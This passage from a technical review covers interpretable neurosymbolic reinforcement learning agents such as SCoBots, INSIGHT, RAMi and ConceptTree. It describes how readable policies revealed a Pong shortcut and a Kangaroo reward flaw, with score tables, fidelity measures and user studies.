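To repair the SCoBot, the researchers deleted the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, up from 17.2, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Without seeing the opponent, it won points with steep shots that are hard to return.

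Reading the tree led the researchers to suspect a specific fault, and they confirmed it by hiding the opponent. The same test revealed the fault in the ordinary agents, which had no tree to read. A readable policy can therefore help uncover a fault in an unreadable one if both learned the same shortcut.

### A faulty reward in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo from monkeys. Punching monkeys also earns points, and agents tended to stay on the bottom floor punching them. A person could see this from the agent's decisions but had to know the purpose of the game to recognise it as a fault.

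The agent was pursuing the reward it had been given, so deleting an input would not have solved this problem. The researchers added a reward for moving towards the next ladder, which meant going left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered ones. Climbing earned a fifth as much per pixel. The guided SCoBots then completed the level, while the unguided SCoBots and the ordinary agents did not.

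The guided agents also averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the unguided ones, so staying on the bottom floor was not the highest-scoring strategy. The unguided agents may have found it before they found a better one.

### Scores on nine games

The researchers compared SCoBots with ordinary agents on nine Atari games, with three training runs for each. "Guided" means an expert selected the concepts and, in some games, added rewards.

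| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Ordinary agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
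| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The guided agents beat the ordinary ones in seven games. The largest improvement from guidance was in Skiing, where random play scores −17,098. On a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for a human, the guided agent reached

$$100 \times \frac{-6{,}530 + 17{,}098}{-4{,}336 + 17{,}098} \approx 83.$$

In Boxing, however, guidance lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0, well below the ordinary agent's. The score may have dropped because the expert had removed the objects' previous positions from the agent's inputs.

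The ordinary agents' scores also depend on the version of the test software. In the version used here, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In an older version, ordinary agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, far more than any agent in the table. So the comparison doesn't show that SCoBots match the best scores ordinary agents can achieve.

SCoBots also had nearly perfect object lists from game memory. The researchers simulated detection errors only for the neural version, not for the trees, whose cutoffs could be more sensitive to them. In the Skiing example, the agent turns right if the flag is more than 15 pixels away. If the true distance is 20 pixels and the skier's and flag's positions each have a random error of 3 pixels, the error in the distance is about 4.2 pixels, and the comparison is wrong in about 12% of frames.

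The trees, which are the form of the policy that people can read, also depended more on relations chosen by people than the neural version did.

### When the agent has to find the objects itself

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* replaces the object lists from game memory with SPACE's detections. A clustering method sorts the detected objects into classes, and a tracker links them between frames. A neural network learns to act on the resulting relations. A method called ECLAIRE then converts the network into if-then rules.

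The table gives average rewards over five episodes for policies distilled from networks with two hidden layers. The maximum possible reward is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Policy and objects | Pong, selected concepts | Pong, all concepts | Boxing, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, true objects | 19.0 | 17.4 | 93.0 |
| Neural, detected objects | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 4.8 | 91.2 |
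| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | −7.6 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, detection caused most of the drop in performance, since the rules did almost as well as the network when both were given the true objects. In Pong, the network performed well with detected objects, but converting it to rules lowered performance considerably unless an expert had first selected the concepts. The best approach for one game may therefore fail in another, and a developer has to test the detector and the rules separately.

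Although every input has a name, the policy is too complex to follow. The researchers acknowledge that there were many rules with long conditions, and that several could apply at once and give different actions. ECLAIRE resolves such conflicts by majority vote. If two rules give "down" and three give "up", the agent moves up, and a person who has found only the two "down" rules will predict the wrong action.

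### Reading a policy or an imitation of it

A decision tree distilled from a network can replace the network or merely describe it. In a SCoBot, the tree chooses the actions, so its tests are the actual reasons for them. If the network keeps control, what matters is how faithfully the tree imitates it. A common measure is the share of visited states in which the readable model $\hat\pi$ and the original policy $\pi$ choose the same action:

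$$F = \Pr_{s \sim \pi}\left[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\right].$$

A tree can have a nearly perfect $F$ and still give a wrong explanation of the network it imitates. Suppose a Pong network follows the opponent's paddle while the tree follows the ball. In ordinary games, the two will nearly always choose the same action, so the tree will seem faithful. A person who reads the tree will conclude that the agent follows the ball, and will be surprised when the agent fails against an invisible opponent.

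*Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents an imitation of this kind. Its method, RAMi, learns disentangled latents for each object and fits a tree that predicts each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's expected result in that situation. The original network still chooses the actions.

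In Flappy Bird, where a bird flies between pillars, one latent represents the vertical distance from the bird to a pillar. RAMi's tree uses it to determine when moving down is advantageous. This tree had 62 leaves, while a standard tree built on pixels needed 1,007 for about the same accuracy. Another pixel tree, with 1,144 leaves, was somewhat more accurate. The accuracy scores measure errors in the predicted advantages, so they don't show how often the tree and the network would choose the same action.

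RAMi's latents may also mean something slightly different from their names. Its encoder receives the agent's action and reward as well as the image, so a latent called "distance to the pillar" can change even if the picture stays the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the latents will have clear meanings in every game.

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes INSIGHT, a system that produces equations that can act as the policy. Two pretrained vision models first find and track objects in about 10,000 frames, and a smaller network learns to predict the objects' coordinates. A neural policy then explores the game using the smaller network's internal features, while a set of short equations is trained to imitate that policy from the coordinates alone. The equations use only constants,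 sums, products, squares and cubes, and a penalty removes unnecessary terms.

INSIGHT scored higher than an ordinary network of the same design in seven of nine Atari games, although scores varied widely between runs in some games. In every game but Breakout, training on reward also made the coordinates more accurate for the objects that the equations used. But in Freeway, the coordinates were still off by an average of about 15% of the screen, so a reader who takes them literally could badly misjudge where the cars are.

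Because the equations are hard for most people to read, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain them. When GPT-4 received only the equations, it gave empty answers, such as saying that the policy was complex. It did better when told what the variables meant and asked to work through the equations in steps. To explain a particular decision, it also received the coordinates and a measure of how strongly each one affected the action.

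In one Pong example, this showed that the agent's decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, the same shortcut the Darmstadt group had found. But GPT-4 misjudged the movement of the agent's own paddle, and one of its claims about when the agent would move up did not clearly follow from the equations. GPT-4's text can therefore misdescribe the policy, which is the equations themselves. Luo and colleagues leave measuring the quality of these explanations to future work.

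COMET, the program by Dillies and colleagues that decodes game memory, explains the game rather than the agent. It finds formulas for how each object's position changes, such as adding the ball's vertical speed to its height, then looks for the variables that control those changes. In Freeway, it correctly found that some cars move every frame and others only every third or fourth frame.

The researchers checked these formulas by changing values in memory and watching the screen. Most were correct, but in Pong the program confused the opponent's speed with the ball's, a mistake similar to the agents' own. Its developers propose having the program change memory values itself to detect such errors. They extracted models only for Pong and Freeway and did not use them to correct an agent, so it is still unknown whether such a model helps people repair a policy.

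### Policies outside Atari

Luo and colleagues also tested INSIGHT in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. After five million steps, INSIGHT succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 49% for the ordinary network. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than ten percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain. Their example explanations are all for Pong.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids imitation by training a tree directly on reward. The tree receives named features extracted from images. Since standard training needs smooth functions, each node begins as a soft choice between its branches,

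$$y = \sigma\left(\alpha(wx - b)\right),$$

where $x$ is one feature and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the choice is. With $w = 1$, $b = 15$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a distance of 20 gives $y = 0.92$, so the tree mostly uses one branch but still gives the other some weight. When the agent is used, each node becomes a hard cutoff that a person can read. The hard tree is the actual policy, though it may act slightly differently from the soft one that went through training.

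A task on a real robot can require many small movements, so *ConceptTree* uses its decision tree only to choose the next skill, and a separate policy carries it out. The tree's choice depends on concepts such as whether a door is open, and it can include concepts from the previous step. The researchers tested ConceptTree with a real robot on four tasks, which were storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, preparing a cola and brewing coffee. It had the best overall completion rates of the methods compared.

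If the robot's state representation wrongly lists a door as closed, a person can change that value and see which skill the tree then selects. In the researchers' case studies, such changes corrected decisions without retraining. They fix only the current decision, and the robot may make the same perceptual error again.

Concept leakage is also possible in ConceptTree, because the concept network is trained partly to predict the expert's next skill and outputs numbers between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no.

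Outside Atari games, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a person correcting an agent that learned to recognize objects without labels and chooses its actions by applying readable rules to them.

### What studies with people have tested

Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 reinforcement learning practitioners about RAMi in Flappy Bird. After watching the decoded picture change with each latent, all 12 correctly described what the latents represented. Seven could do this for importance maps and four for a tree based on groups of pixels. Ten preferred RAMi's tree to the other explanations. The participants did not know which method the researchers had developed, but they only described and ranked explanations and did not predict what the agent would do.

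In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) produced readable policies by fitting decision trees and linear models to the actions of trained networks. They gave participants the readable policy and selected Atari states, and asked them to predict the agent's action. Participants also watched pairs of clips, one of the original agent and one of the readable policy, and rated how much they trusted each.

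The inputs to these readable policies are 16 unnamed numbers that a convolutional network computes from the image. A person can compare one of these numbers with a cutoff and correctly predict the agent's action without knowing how the number relates to ghosts or pellets. The prediction task therefore tests whether people can follow the rule, but not whether they understand why the agent chose the action. In addition, one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, so anyone could predict its actions without a tree.

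Because studies with people are expensive, many researchers use substitutes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how long a policy takes to run and how much memory it needs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of distilled trees and treats smaller size as a sign of interpretability. These measures are useful for comparing policies with the same inputs, but they can't show whether a person understands a policy. A tree whose inputs are 16 unnamed numbers can be as small and fast as one whose inputs are distances between named objects.

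No published study appears to have tested whether people can find and repair a fault in an agent trained from images when given a readable version of its policy. In Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing, the researchers who built the agents found and repaired the faults. They knew the system well and, unlike an ordinary user, could retrain it as often as they liked.
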